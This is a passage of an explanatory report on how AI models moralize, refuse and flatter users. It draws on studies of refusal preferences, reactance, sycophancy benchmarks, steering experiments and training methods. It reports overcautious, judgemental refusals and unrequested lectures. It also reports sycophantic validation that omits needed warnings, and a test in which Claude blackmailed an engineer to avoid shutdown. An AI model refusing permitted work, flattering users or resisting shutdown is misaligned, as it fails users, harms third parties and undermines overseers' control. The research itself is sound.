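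People can also respond to refusals by using another model. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) analysed votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) using a discrete choice model, which infers people's preferences from the options they select. It covered whether users make risky requests and which language model they choose, given that it might refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for users with risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that if all models had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones. A strict refusal may therefore send a user to a more permissive model without changing what she wants to do. Their analysis concerns only whether models refuse,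 so it doesn't show how many users would stay if the refusals were politer.

### Reactance and resentment of moral reproach

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the theory of *psychological reactance* in 1966. It holds that when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened, they become motivated to restore it, often by holding on to the threatened choice. A user who is told not to lie to her sister in a text may become more determined to send it. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) reviews research suggesting that this can happen even when people agree with the recommendation, so a user who values honesty may still object to a lecture about it.

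Cox and colleagues tested reactance to a chatbot with 158 participants. Each participant imagined having resolved to behave better, for example by eating healthily or flying less, and then told the chatbot about a plan to do the opposite. GPT-4o generated the chatbot's reply in one of three styles:

- Direct: "You should not use a hosepipe", followed by what the user should do instead.
- Polite: "I respect your choice, but have you considered" something else.
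- A slip: the chatbot begins to criticize the plan, hesitates and corrects itself with a gentle suggestion.

Participants then rated the reply on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Direct advice made people angrier than polite advice and seemed less persuasive. The slip is perhaps more informative about moralizing. Its final suggestion was as gentle as the polite one, but people had already glimpsed the criticism behind it, and they felt about as angry and threatened as they did after direct advice. An assistant that writes "I'm not judging you, but…" may provoke the same reaction.

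None of the ratings was high, so the direct advice caused only mild irritation. Most of the advice wasn't moral. The scenarios closest to moral advice concerned choices that affect society, such as flying or wasting water. The polite style was more persuasive by 1.08 points in those scenarios, but by only 0.56 points in scenarios about the user's own health, sleep or money. This fits the idea that people resist moral pressure more than practical advice, but the scenarios differed in other ways too. Participants also found the polite replies less surprising, and some found them boring.

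Reminding people that they are free to refuse may also reduce reactance. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which a direct request followed by this reminder seemed less threatening, and led to more compliance, than either a direct or a polite request alone. The dinner assistant could similarly write the text and add, "You might prefer to tell her the truth, but it's up to you." This acknowledges the user's right to decide, although it still raises a subject she didn't ask about.

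Reactance explains why people dislike pressure of any kind. Moral reproach adds the suggestion that the listener is a worse person than the speaker. Julia Minson and Benoît Monin studied this in *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012) by asking meat eaters about vegetarians. Forty-seven percent of participants associated negative words with vegetarians, and those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior gave words that were more negative. In a second experiment, people rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them.

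No vegetarian had criticized anyone in these experiments, so the participants resented criticism they only expected. A user with similar expectations of an assistant might hear an accusation in "I can't help with that". If so, she may still feel judged after the refusal is reworded to remove any moral judgement. A model that represents the user's disapproval would then have to account for her expectations as well as the assistant's words.

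Cox, Nahar, Zheng and their respective colleagues all recruited participants in the United States through the research platform Prolific. Matsumoto's objection to treating negative face as universal suggests that people elsewhere may have different ideas about who is entitled to advise whom.

### When a request deserves condemnation

Some requests do deserve moral condemnation. In one example from *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a user asks how to paralyse their own daughter with injections so they can exploit her for money and sympathy. An older version of GPT-4 replied, "I'm really sorry, but I can't assist with that request", which would equally suit a harmless request that it was unable to fulfil. If a person answered this way, we'd wonder whether they had understood the request. An assistant that never names cruelty might also seem to object to it only because of a rule.

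The usual conditions for having the standing to blame someone seem easier to meet when an assistant refuses. It isn't complicit, unlike the dinner assistant, which wrote the lie it criticized. Being asked to take part also arguably makes the matter its business. Similarly, a person who declines to join in a crime can reasonably say why.

Users also seem to accept ethical refusals more readily when a request is clearly harmful. Pasch ran the prompts behind 2,655 ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content. When the tool flagged the prompt, the refusal won 11 percent of comparisons and lost 43 percent, compared with 7 and 55 percent when it didn't. The rest were ties. The win rate reached 15 percent for prompts about illicit activity and 17 percent for hate, though only 41 refusals fell into the hate category. Part of this difference may arise because the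 other model is also more likely to refuse a harmful prompt, in which case the first refusal can't lose to a helpful answer.

Seventy percent of the refusals were to prompts that the tool hadn't flagged, many of which asked for things like jokes or ways to cheat in video games. The case for condemning cruelty doesn't justify moral judgement in most of these refusals.

An assistant also often can't tell who deserves condemnation. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a request for classic jokes, which could come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for material to offend people. Suppose 100 people ask how phishing emails persuade their victims, and 10 of them intend to send some. Refusing everyone withholds information from 90 harmless people, which might be justified if the other 10 could do enough damage. Condemning everyone would also accuse those 90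 of something they never intended, and would prevent no further harm unless it changed the minds of the 10. An assistant therefore needs stronger evidence to condemn a user than to refuse a request. The request about the daughter provides that evidence, because the user states the cruel purpose in it.

It is unclear whether condemnation changes anyone's mind. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people playing malicious users reacted more negatively to a justified refusal than people playing innocent users did to an unjustified one. These participants were acting, but real wrongdoers probably dislike refusals too, and reactance theory predicts that some would become more determined. But harshness can also motivate people. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which impolite robots made people exercise harder than polite ones did.

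A refusal can be firm without reproaching the user. Cox and colleagues cite research by Mott and colleagues in which people generally preferred robots to respond directly and formally to inappropriate requests. They also describe a study in which softening a refusal to a friend with words such as "could" or "may" seemed polite but didn't necessarily stop the friend from asking again. An unhedged "No, I won't help with that" can therefore respect the user, and most of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected were already that explicit.

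When an assistant has good reason to condemn a request, it can judge the act without diagnosing the person. For example, it can say "That would cripple her, and I won't help you do it," which explains why it refuses but makes no claim about the user's urges or mental health.

A representation of disapproval of moralizing should distinguish the sentence about the daughter from "Honesty matters in families". If researchers steered a model towards this disapproval, unwelcome remarks about white lies should disappear, but the sentence about the daughter should remain. If that sentence disappeared too, the representation would more likely be of disapproval of moral judgement in general.

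## How less lecturing can become sycophancy

An assistant that learns to leave out moral remarks may also leave out things its users need to hear. Suppose the dinner user has complained about the sermon. The next morning, in the same conversation, she asks for a message telling her employer that she is ill, and adds that employers never check. The assistant writes only the message. It avoids another sermon by not telling her that lying to her employer is wrong, but it also fails to mention that some employers ask for a doctor's note. She could lose her job over that mistake, and she would probably have wanted to know.

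An assistant that leaves out a correction to keep a user happy is being sycophantic, because it puts what the user wants to hear ahead of sound advice.

### From a complaint to a missing warning

Three steps could lead from her complaint to the missing correction:

1. The model infers that the user dislikes moral comment.
2. It treats her approval as the aim of its next reply.
3. It leaves out whatever she might not like, including the correction.

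The first inference is right and is an example of attributed disapproval. The second is a mistake, because she objected to one kind of remark and never asked the assistant to agree with her. Models seem prone to this mistake. *Social Priors* (2026) cites research finding that sycophancy stems from a model's assumptions about the user, most often that she is seeking validation. The model often doesn't state these assumptions, but researchers can get it to. *SyPS* (2026) reports that sycophancy also depends on cues in the user's wording, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation. A complaint about preaching may be another such cue.

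The third step depends on how well the model distinguishes moralizing from warnings. Both are unrequested, imply that the user's plan has a flaw, and often contain words like "should" and "important". A model that has learned to avoid remarks with these features could easily drop warnings along with the moralizing.

*The geometry of yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to testing the chain. It used 100 prompts in which a user makes a questionable claim, such as a pseudoscientific theory or a bad business idea. In one version of each prompt, the user then repeats the claim with some frustration and accuses the model of being dismissive or closed-minded, without offering new evidence. The open model Qwen 2.5 32B was more sycophantic in these longer conversations than in single replies, but either the accusation or the repetition could have caused the increase.

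A cleaner experiment, which nobody appears to have published, would vary only the complaint. The user would say she didn't want a sermon, say the last answer was too long, or say nothing, and then make the same request with the same factual mistake in it. If the assistant corrected the mistake less often after the complaint about sermons than after the one about length, her dislike of moralizing would have suppressed a correction that had nothing to do with morality.

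### Steering towards warmth and away from it

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors they computed from Claude's stories also affect sycophancy. Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering away from these emotions made it less sycophantic but harsher.

The experiment changed the strength of emotions, so it doesn't show what would happen to flattery if a developer reduced moral comment and left the model's warmth alone. The result could suggest that an assistant's tone lies on a single scale from flattery to harshness, so that making it less harsh would also make it more flattering. Even then, moralizing is different from harshness. "That's a stupid excuse" is harsh and has no moral content, while "Honesty matters in families" moralizes in a mild tone.

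The trade-off also varies between models. *The geometry of yes* repeated the experiment on Qwen and on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using a direction averaged from "happy", "loving" and "proud". Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply was sycophantic and whether it was warm, neutral or harsh. Without steering, about 20 percent of Qwen's replies and 17 percent of Gemma's were sycophantic, and steering towards the positive emotions raised both rates. Strong steering the other way made Qwen harsher, but Gemma never became harsh, possibly in part because it was steered less strongly, by at most 20 percent of the activations' typical length compared with 50 percent for Qwen.

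*The geometry of yes* also tested whether a drive for approval explains the effect. It computed a second direction from stories about approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. Steering along this direction raised sycophancy to about 80 percent in Qwen and 62 percent in Gemma, but the direction overlapped heavily with the positive-emotion direction, with a similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma. After subtracting this overlap, it found that the remainder lowered sycophancy while the replies stayed warm. In Qwen the rate ended at about 18 percent, hardly below where it started, so the safer conclusion is that the remainder no longer raised sycophancy. The positive-emotion direction still raised sycophancy after its overlap with the approval direction was subtracted.

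This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the second step of the chain, in which the model treats approval as its aim, because the stories were about characters who want approval. A model can learn to produce replies that win approval because training rewarded them, without representing itself as a people-pleaser. The more useful result is that warmth and sycophancy can vary separately, at least in these two models, so an assistant could correct the user's belief about employers in a friendly way.

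### Whether lecturing and flattery are opposites

A reply can both lecture and flatter, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. The table shows what the assistant might add to the text message about dinner.

| | Doesn't flatter | Flatters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Doesn't lecture** | Nothing | "What a thoughtful way to let her down!" |
| **Lectures** | "Honesty matters in families." | "You're far too good a sister to lie to her." |

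The last reply praises the user's character and tells her what to do in the same sentence. People often do this to each other. The praise meets her wish for approval, but the instruction still pressures her decision, so she may find the reply as irritating as the plain sermon, or more so. The empty reply neither praises nor instructs her. It isn't sycophantic, because she asked only for a text and holds no mistaken belief that the assistant should correct.

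An assistant can also flatter the user by moralizing about someone else, as in "You deserve an evening to yourself, and your sister has no right to make you feel guilty." Even a user who hates being lectured may enjoy this reply. Training an assistant to avoid remarks that users resent could therefore fail to discourage such replies, because the only person with a reason to object, the sister, isn't part of the conversation.

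Moral judgement can even comfort people. Hu and Zhang (2026), in *How AI and Humans Express Comfort Differently*, applied the appraisal framework to 194,141 words written by Reddit users and ChatGPT on eight counselling themes. ChatGPT used more evaluative language than the Reddit users but varied it less, and it mainly comforted people by evaluating their behaviour and circumstances positively. Reddit users often made negative moral judgements, which signalled where they stood and reduced social distance. When ChatGPT was negative, it mostly criticized events rather than people.

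In the appraisal framework's terms, ChatGPT expressed its criticism as appreciation, while the Reddit users expressed more of theirs as judgement. If the dinner user said that her sister had made her feel guilty for cancelling, a Reddit user might reply "That was selfish of her", and ChatGPT might reply "That sounds like a painful situation". The first reply moralizes and is arguably more comforting. It may also be unfair to the sister, whose side nobody has heard.

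Inside a model, the question is how the directions for lecturing and flattery relate. Let l and f be these directions, each of length 1. Pushing the activations a distance α away from lecturing changes their projection onto the flattery direction by

change in flattery = −α cos(l, f)

If the cosine between the model's internal directions for lecturing and flattery is −1, the two are opposite ends of one scale, and each unit less of lecturing adds a unit of flattery. At −0.3, moving 2 units away from lecturing would add 0.6 units of flattery, and at 0, a developer can reduce either one without affecting the other. No published study appears to have measured this cosine, and a measured value would describe only the activations, so researchers would still have to count flattering replies.

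Two papers disagree about whether sycophancy is one thing. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and excessive praise. In three models from the Qwen and Llama families, steering along one direction changed the matching behaviour and had little effect on the other two. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found instead that the forms it studied share one dominant axis and differ along several weaker ones. A single vector can therefore change how sycophantic a model is but can't separate the forms.

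Whether less lecturing leads to more sycophancy may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering vectors for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about equally well on both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. If two kinds of sycophancy can be this separate in Llama, lecturing and flattery probably aren't exact opposites there. They could be more closely related in another model.

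Training can also make an assistant less exasperated without making it more enthusiastic. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's training as an assistant lowered the activation of both "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", and raised that of "reflective" and "gloomy".

### How often models side with the user

Early research on sycophancy mostly measured whether models agree with false statements. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what was right for you".

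Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In every post, the readers had blamed the writer. On average, the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51 percent of cases. The researchers also collected 6,560 statements about problematic actions, including deception and irresponsible behaviour. Of the models' replies that took a clear position on the action, 47 percent endorsed it.

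*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark from much of the same team, defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face. By that definition, sycophancy and lecturing are opposite failures, because a lecture threatens the user's face unnecessarily. But an assistant can protect one part of a user's face while threatening another. For example, "You're far too good a sister to lie to her" praises the user while pressing her not to lie.

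Siding with users can make them less conciliatory. In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. *ELEPHANT* found that preference datasets also reward social sycophancy, so a developer who trains on such ratings may be pushing the model towards the second step of the chain.

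Cheng and colleagues noticed that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. This suggests that an assistant could avoid flattery without preaching by mentioning that person. In the dinner example, the assistant could write the text message and add, "She may already have started cooking, so it's worth sending this soon." This takes the sister into account and helps the user without judging the lie.

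More recently, in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four models through both the companies' consumer apps and the interfaces for software developers. In April and May 2026, they gave the models 1,000 posts whose writers the forum's users had blamed. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply validated the writer and whether it accepted the writer's framing of the situation.

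A separate measure gave the models 1,000 other conflicts, each once as told by the person readers had cleared and once as told by the person at fault. The models had to answer with one of the forum's two verdicts and no explanation. Clearing both narrators of a conflict counted as moral sycophancy.

| Model | Validates the user (app) | Accepts the user's framing (app) | Clears both sides (developer access) | Clears both sides (app) |
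| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96% | 93% | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 60% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 59% | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90% | 63% | 82% | 43% |

The figures in the first two columns are probably too high. Among replies on which two human annotators agreed, GPT-4o judged that 52 percent accepted the user's framing, while the humans judged that 30 percent did. Its agreement with them was weak on both framing (a kappa of 0.29) and validation (0.35). Validation can also be appropriate, since a reply can acknowledge that someone is upset and still say she was wrong.

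The last two columns, which don't depend on a judge, show that the app more than doubled ChatGPT's rate and nearly halved DeepSeek's. Apps often add instructions to make a model warmer, and Klem and Peters cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. But Klem and Peters couldn't determine what caused the differences in their own results. Nearly all research on sycophancy uses developer access, so it may not describe what most people see.

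A model may also clear both narrators because it is reluctant to condemn anyone, not because it favours whoever is speaking. To tell which, researchers could have a neutral narrator describe each conflict and ask the model about each person in turn. If the model blames the guilty person in the neutral version but clears him when he tells the story himself, it is siding with the narrator. If it clears him in both versions, it is avoiding moral judgement in general. Either tendency would fail a user who sincerely asks whether she behaved badly, but only the general avoidance is what we would expect from a model that disapproves of moralizing too strongly.

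### The withdrawn GPT-4o update and later models

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update* that the update made ChatGPT "overly flattering or agreeable", and that OpenAI released it although some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off". According to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, the company began restoring an earlier version on April 28. It explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback when adjusting the model's personality.

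That explanation fits the second step of the chain, in which approval becomes the aim. Reducing moralizing isn't part of the explanation, so the incident isn't evidence that less lecturing causes flattery. The incident does show that an assistant can become too flattering without anyone intending it, and that a developer can miss the problem before release.

Open flattery seems to have declined since then. Klem and Peters cite an audit by Kirgis and colleagues that held long simulated conversations with ChatGPT and scored each reply's praise and sycophancy on a scale up to 3. The average fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5. GPT-5's refusals were also far more judgemental than GPT-4o's. We would expect this pattern if praise and judgement were opposite ends of a single scale, but this is only one pair of models, and they differed in many other ways.

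OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) stated that Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". Astra also handled harmful requests more safely, so reducing caveats didn't require accepting worse behaviour on those requests. That is encouraging, but a model can refuse to help with fraud and still assure a user that she was right to snap at her sister. Klem and Peters collected their data before Astra's release, so their figures can't show whether it validates users more or less than earlier models did.

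### Two complaints about one model

Some people complain that assistants moralize too much, and others that they validate too much. Both can be right about the same model. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on harmful requests, and Klem and Peters tested both on personal conflicts:

| Model | Presents the request as wrong when refusing | Clears both sides of a conflict (app) |
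| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 | 61% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 38% |

A user who asks either model about a risky topic may well get a reproach, but may get reassurance when she describes a quarrel in which she was at fault. The percentages concern different prompts, so they don't contradict each other. The harm in a harmful request is often explicit, while someone describing a quarrel usually gives excuses and leaves out the other person's side.

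Models' ratings of behaviour fit this pattern. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how research led by Matthew Grizzard compared predictions from GPT-4o and an older model with the average ratings of 940 people. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral actions as better. If a user's account of her own conduct makes a bad action look neutral, a model with this tendency will switch from judging her too severely to judging her too kindly. GPT-4o is now old, so newer models may be better calibrated.

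Unnecessary lecturing mostly annoys the user, who can complain or give the answer a low rating. Unnecessary validation often harms someone outside the conversation, such as a sister who never gets an apology, and the user may rate it highly. User feedback will therefore reveal too much lecturing more reliably than too much validation. A developer who counted only moral remarks and complaints would record an improvement when the assistant wrote the message to the employer and left out the doctor's note.

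## How training shapes an assistant's moral tone

A developer who wants an assistant to moralize less but still tell the user about the doctor's note has to describe that difference and then train a model on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how their assistants should behave. Training can still produce the wrong behavior, because a model learns from particular rewards and texts, and several different behaviors may be equally consistent with them.

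### What the developers want

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 ways in which Claude could be annoying or unhelpful out of excessive caution, including lecturing or moralizing when nobody has asked for ethical guidance and using needlessly preachy, sanctimonious or paternalistic wording. These are separate faults. An unrequested remark such as "Honesty matters in families" is a clearer example of the first than the second, because its wording is mild.

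Askell and colleagues also hold Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow. It shouldn't even tell white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. These rules cover only what Claude itself asserts, so they don't call for a lecture about the dinner excuse. Whether Claude should help with a user's lie depends on the harm the lie could do. The table applies the constitution to the dinner conversation and the later message to the employer.

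| What the assistant might write | What the constitution implies |
| --- | --- |
| The text with the false excuse | Probably acceptable, since the lie is the user's and does little harm |
| "Honesty matters in families" | A fault, since she didn't ask for ethical guidance |
| "Your employer may want a doctor's note" | Encouraged, under a weak duty to offer information she would want |
| "I'm sure your sister won't mind" | Ruled out if the assistant doesn't believe it |
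| A deliberately vague answer to "Am I behaving badly?" | Ruled out as cowardice |

Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". For example, if someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have saved the animal. It can say that such things are clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Askell similarly says that telling people hard things without harshness is a way of caring for them.

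Askell and colleagues suggest checking an answer by imagining two journalists, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy assistants. A good answer would give neither of them anything to report. The sermon about dinner would interest the second journalist, and leaving out the doctor's note might interest the first if the user lost her job.

The constitution relies more on explanations than on rules because Askell and colleagues expect narrow rules to have broad side effects. In their example, a model that follows a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. A rule never to mention ethics unprompted could similarly teach the model that it doesn't care who gets hurt.

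Askell and colleagues write in the constitution that people see various forms of moralizing as disrespectful. A model trained on the document therefore encounters explicit disapproval of moralizing, though it may not apply that disapproval to its own sentences.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that a revision in October 2026 organized it around five values: care, human agency, honesty and transparency, minimizing harm, and staying faithful to what people intend. The revision also dropped most of the detailed style rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), so a model has to infer much of its tone from the values.

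Human agency is probably the most useful of the five values here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The doctor's note does this because knowing about it helps the user make a better decision. The sermon contains nothing new to her and presses her towards one choice. Care is less decisive because it extends to everyone affected, including the sister.

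The revised Spec also has guidance on using context, such as earlier messages and memories, to understand what people want. The user's complaint about the sermon is such context, and a model that reads too much into it may leave out warnings along with the moralizing.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in substance to the old one, and criticizes many of the new examples because several considerations already settle their answers. Examples about tone could have the same problem. "Don't lecture someone who wants a lasagne recipe" teaches little, because almost any theory of good manners gives the same answer. The employer message would teach more, because the assistant has to drop one unrequested remark and keep another.

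OpenAI also still adjusts tone directly. On the day it published the new Spec, it updated free users' version of GPT-6 to reduce flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

### Training on ratings and rules

The standard way to train an assistant on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model learns from people's choices instead of an LLM judge's. Developers usually also penalize the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. If training struck the best possible balance between reward and penalty, it would change the odds of answer A over answer B as follows:

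new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Here r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 30 percent of replies to requests like the dinner one contain a moral remark, and these replies receive 1 point less reward than plain ones. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a remark by e^(−2) ≈ 0.14, so the share of replies containing one falls from 30 percent to about 5 percent.

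Raters may have disliked the remark because it moralized, because it made the answer longer, or because they think white lies are fine, but the reward doesn't record the reason. The assistant can learn about the reason only from how rewards vary across many examples.

Raters may not push against moralizing at all. Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI warned in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that if raters lack precise instructions, their choices can make a model overly cautious or judgemental. Mu and colleagues therefore scored such features explicitly:

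1. The developer writes statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains judgemental language" or "contains an apology".
2. For each kind of request, the developer ranks combinations of these features from ideal to unacceptable.
3. An LLM judge estimates the probability p that each statement is true of a new answer.
4. A weighted sum of these probabilities, with weights w chosen to reproduce the ranking, is added to the ordinary reward.

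total reward = r + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose a scolding refusal scores 2.0 on the ordinary reward model, because it also offers advice, and a plain refusal scores 1.4. The judge gives a probability of judgemental language of 0.9 for the scolding refusal and 0.1 for the plain one. Multiplying these probabilities by the weight of −1.5 and adding the results to the scores gives 2.0 − 1.35 = 0.65 for the scolding refusal and 1.4 − 0.15 = 1.25 for the plain one, so the plain refusal now scores higher.

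Mu and colleagues reported that their method achieved an F1 score of 97.1 for balancing the avoidance of unsafe answers against the avoidance of needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. Their ideal response to a clearly harmful request was a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't comply. GPT-4o's stock refusal was much like this, apologizing and almost never judging. This suggests how a rule can remove judgement from refusals without teaching a model when judgement is unwelcome. A rule for refusals would also not affect the dinner remark, because the assistant complied with that request.

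OpenAI later changed what it rewards. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan Yuan and colleagues describe training that assesses the safety of the answer instead of sorting requests into ones to fulfil and ones to refuse. The reward multiplies two scores:

reward = safety × helpfulness

The scores below are invented, for a user who asks how phishing emails persuade their victims.

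| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A phishing email that is ready to send | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| An explanation of the usual tricks | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The same explanation, after a warning that deceiving people is wrong | 1 | 0.8 or less | 0.8 or less |

This method gives the assistant a strong reason to avoid bare refusals. It discourages moralizing only if the helpfulness grader penalizes it, and LLM judges don't reliably do so. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, condemned requests in its refusals far more often than GPT-4o did. This may be partly because a fuller answer has more room for moral judgement than a stock sentence, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

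### Training on documents and reasons

Training with ratings and rules rewards an assistant for what it writes. Anthropic also trains on texts that explain why one action is better than another. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses its constitution to generate training data and to rank responses.

The best evidence on whether reasons help comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets, then measured how often it committed serious misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional tests where it acted on its own.

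| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar tests, with answers that avoid the misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar tests, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of correct behaviour hardly helped until the answers also included the reasons for that behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues selected answers with the preference model from their ordinary training instead of an LLM judge, the results were even worse, probably because that model judged such situations poorly.

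The advice dataset is the most striking because it contains ordinary conversations in which the *user* has the dilemma. It also did better than the similar tests on a broader assessment of misconduct. The most important step in making it was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution available, and without that step misconduct was 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on both documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This combination reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one set of experiments, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Some of the stories show an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrate its thinking. Unlike an answer that simply omits a remark about honesty, a similar story could show the assistant considering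 the remark and leaving it out because the user hadn't asked.

None of these experiments measured tone. The method might even encourage lecturing, since the successful answers reason openly about ethics. That reasoning is welcome in the advice dataset, where the user has asked for help with an ethical problem, but a model might do the same when someone only wants help writing a text message. Researchers could test this by counting unrequested moral remarks before and after the training.

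After training on documents, the models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think?" A model might similarly report that Claude dislikes preaching but still preach in its own answers.

### A reward that favoured "must"

A model can pick up a moral tone that nobody meant to reward. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a model for arguing well about moral dilemmas, hoping that better arguments would lead to better judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic solver to check that each involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. They paired each dilemma with each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's, to make 780 prompts.

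Google's small open model Gemma 4 4B wrote eight arguments for each prompt. The same model then compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders. If its preference depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie. From these results, the researchers estimated a strength s for each argument:

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1 to allow for ties. With ν = 1.5, two equally strong arguments each win with probability 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and tie with probability 0.2. The reward was an argument's strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others, and training favoured arguments that beat the average of the other seven.

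The researchers compared the model's answers on its first and second passes through the dilemmas, using 101 features of style. Words like "must" and "should" increased by 1.01 standard deviations, or 0.26 after correcting for the greater length of the later answers. "Because" and "even if" became rarer and "thus" became more common, as the model gave fewer reasons and concessions and more verdicts. The pattern was nearly the same whichever ethical theory the model was arguing from.

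The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style, even though the judging prompt was about the quality of arguments. The judge still agreed with human ratings 78.5 percent of the time when it gave a consistent preference between arguments written by people.

"Must" isn't always moral. In one of the published examples, the model writes that "we must move beyond sentimentality", which tells the reader how to think about the problem. The prompts also asked for moral argument, so none of this was unrequested. Tests on other material are more relevant to an assistant's tone:

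| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice on everyday conflicts | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The directness carried over to everyday advice. Indirect advice fell by 19.3 percentage points in the original ratings, but by only 10.6 when a larger model rated the same answers. Training didn't improve the model's judgement, and the model was about as sycophantic as before. This suggests that lecturing and flattery aren't opposite ends of one scale, because if they were, the more prescriptive model should have flattered less.

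De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, once per set-up, and nobody rated its new arguments by hand. They can't tell whether the style came from having a model judge itself or would appear with any judge of argument quality. Dilemmas without a literary source produced much the same style, so nineteenth-century prose didn't cause it. The practical lesson for developers is to check how a reward changes the use of words like "must", even if the reward has nothing to do with tone.

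### GPT‑5.3 Instant

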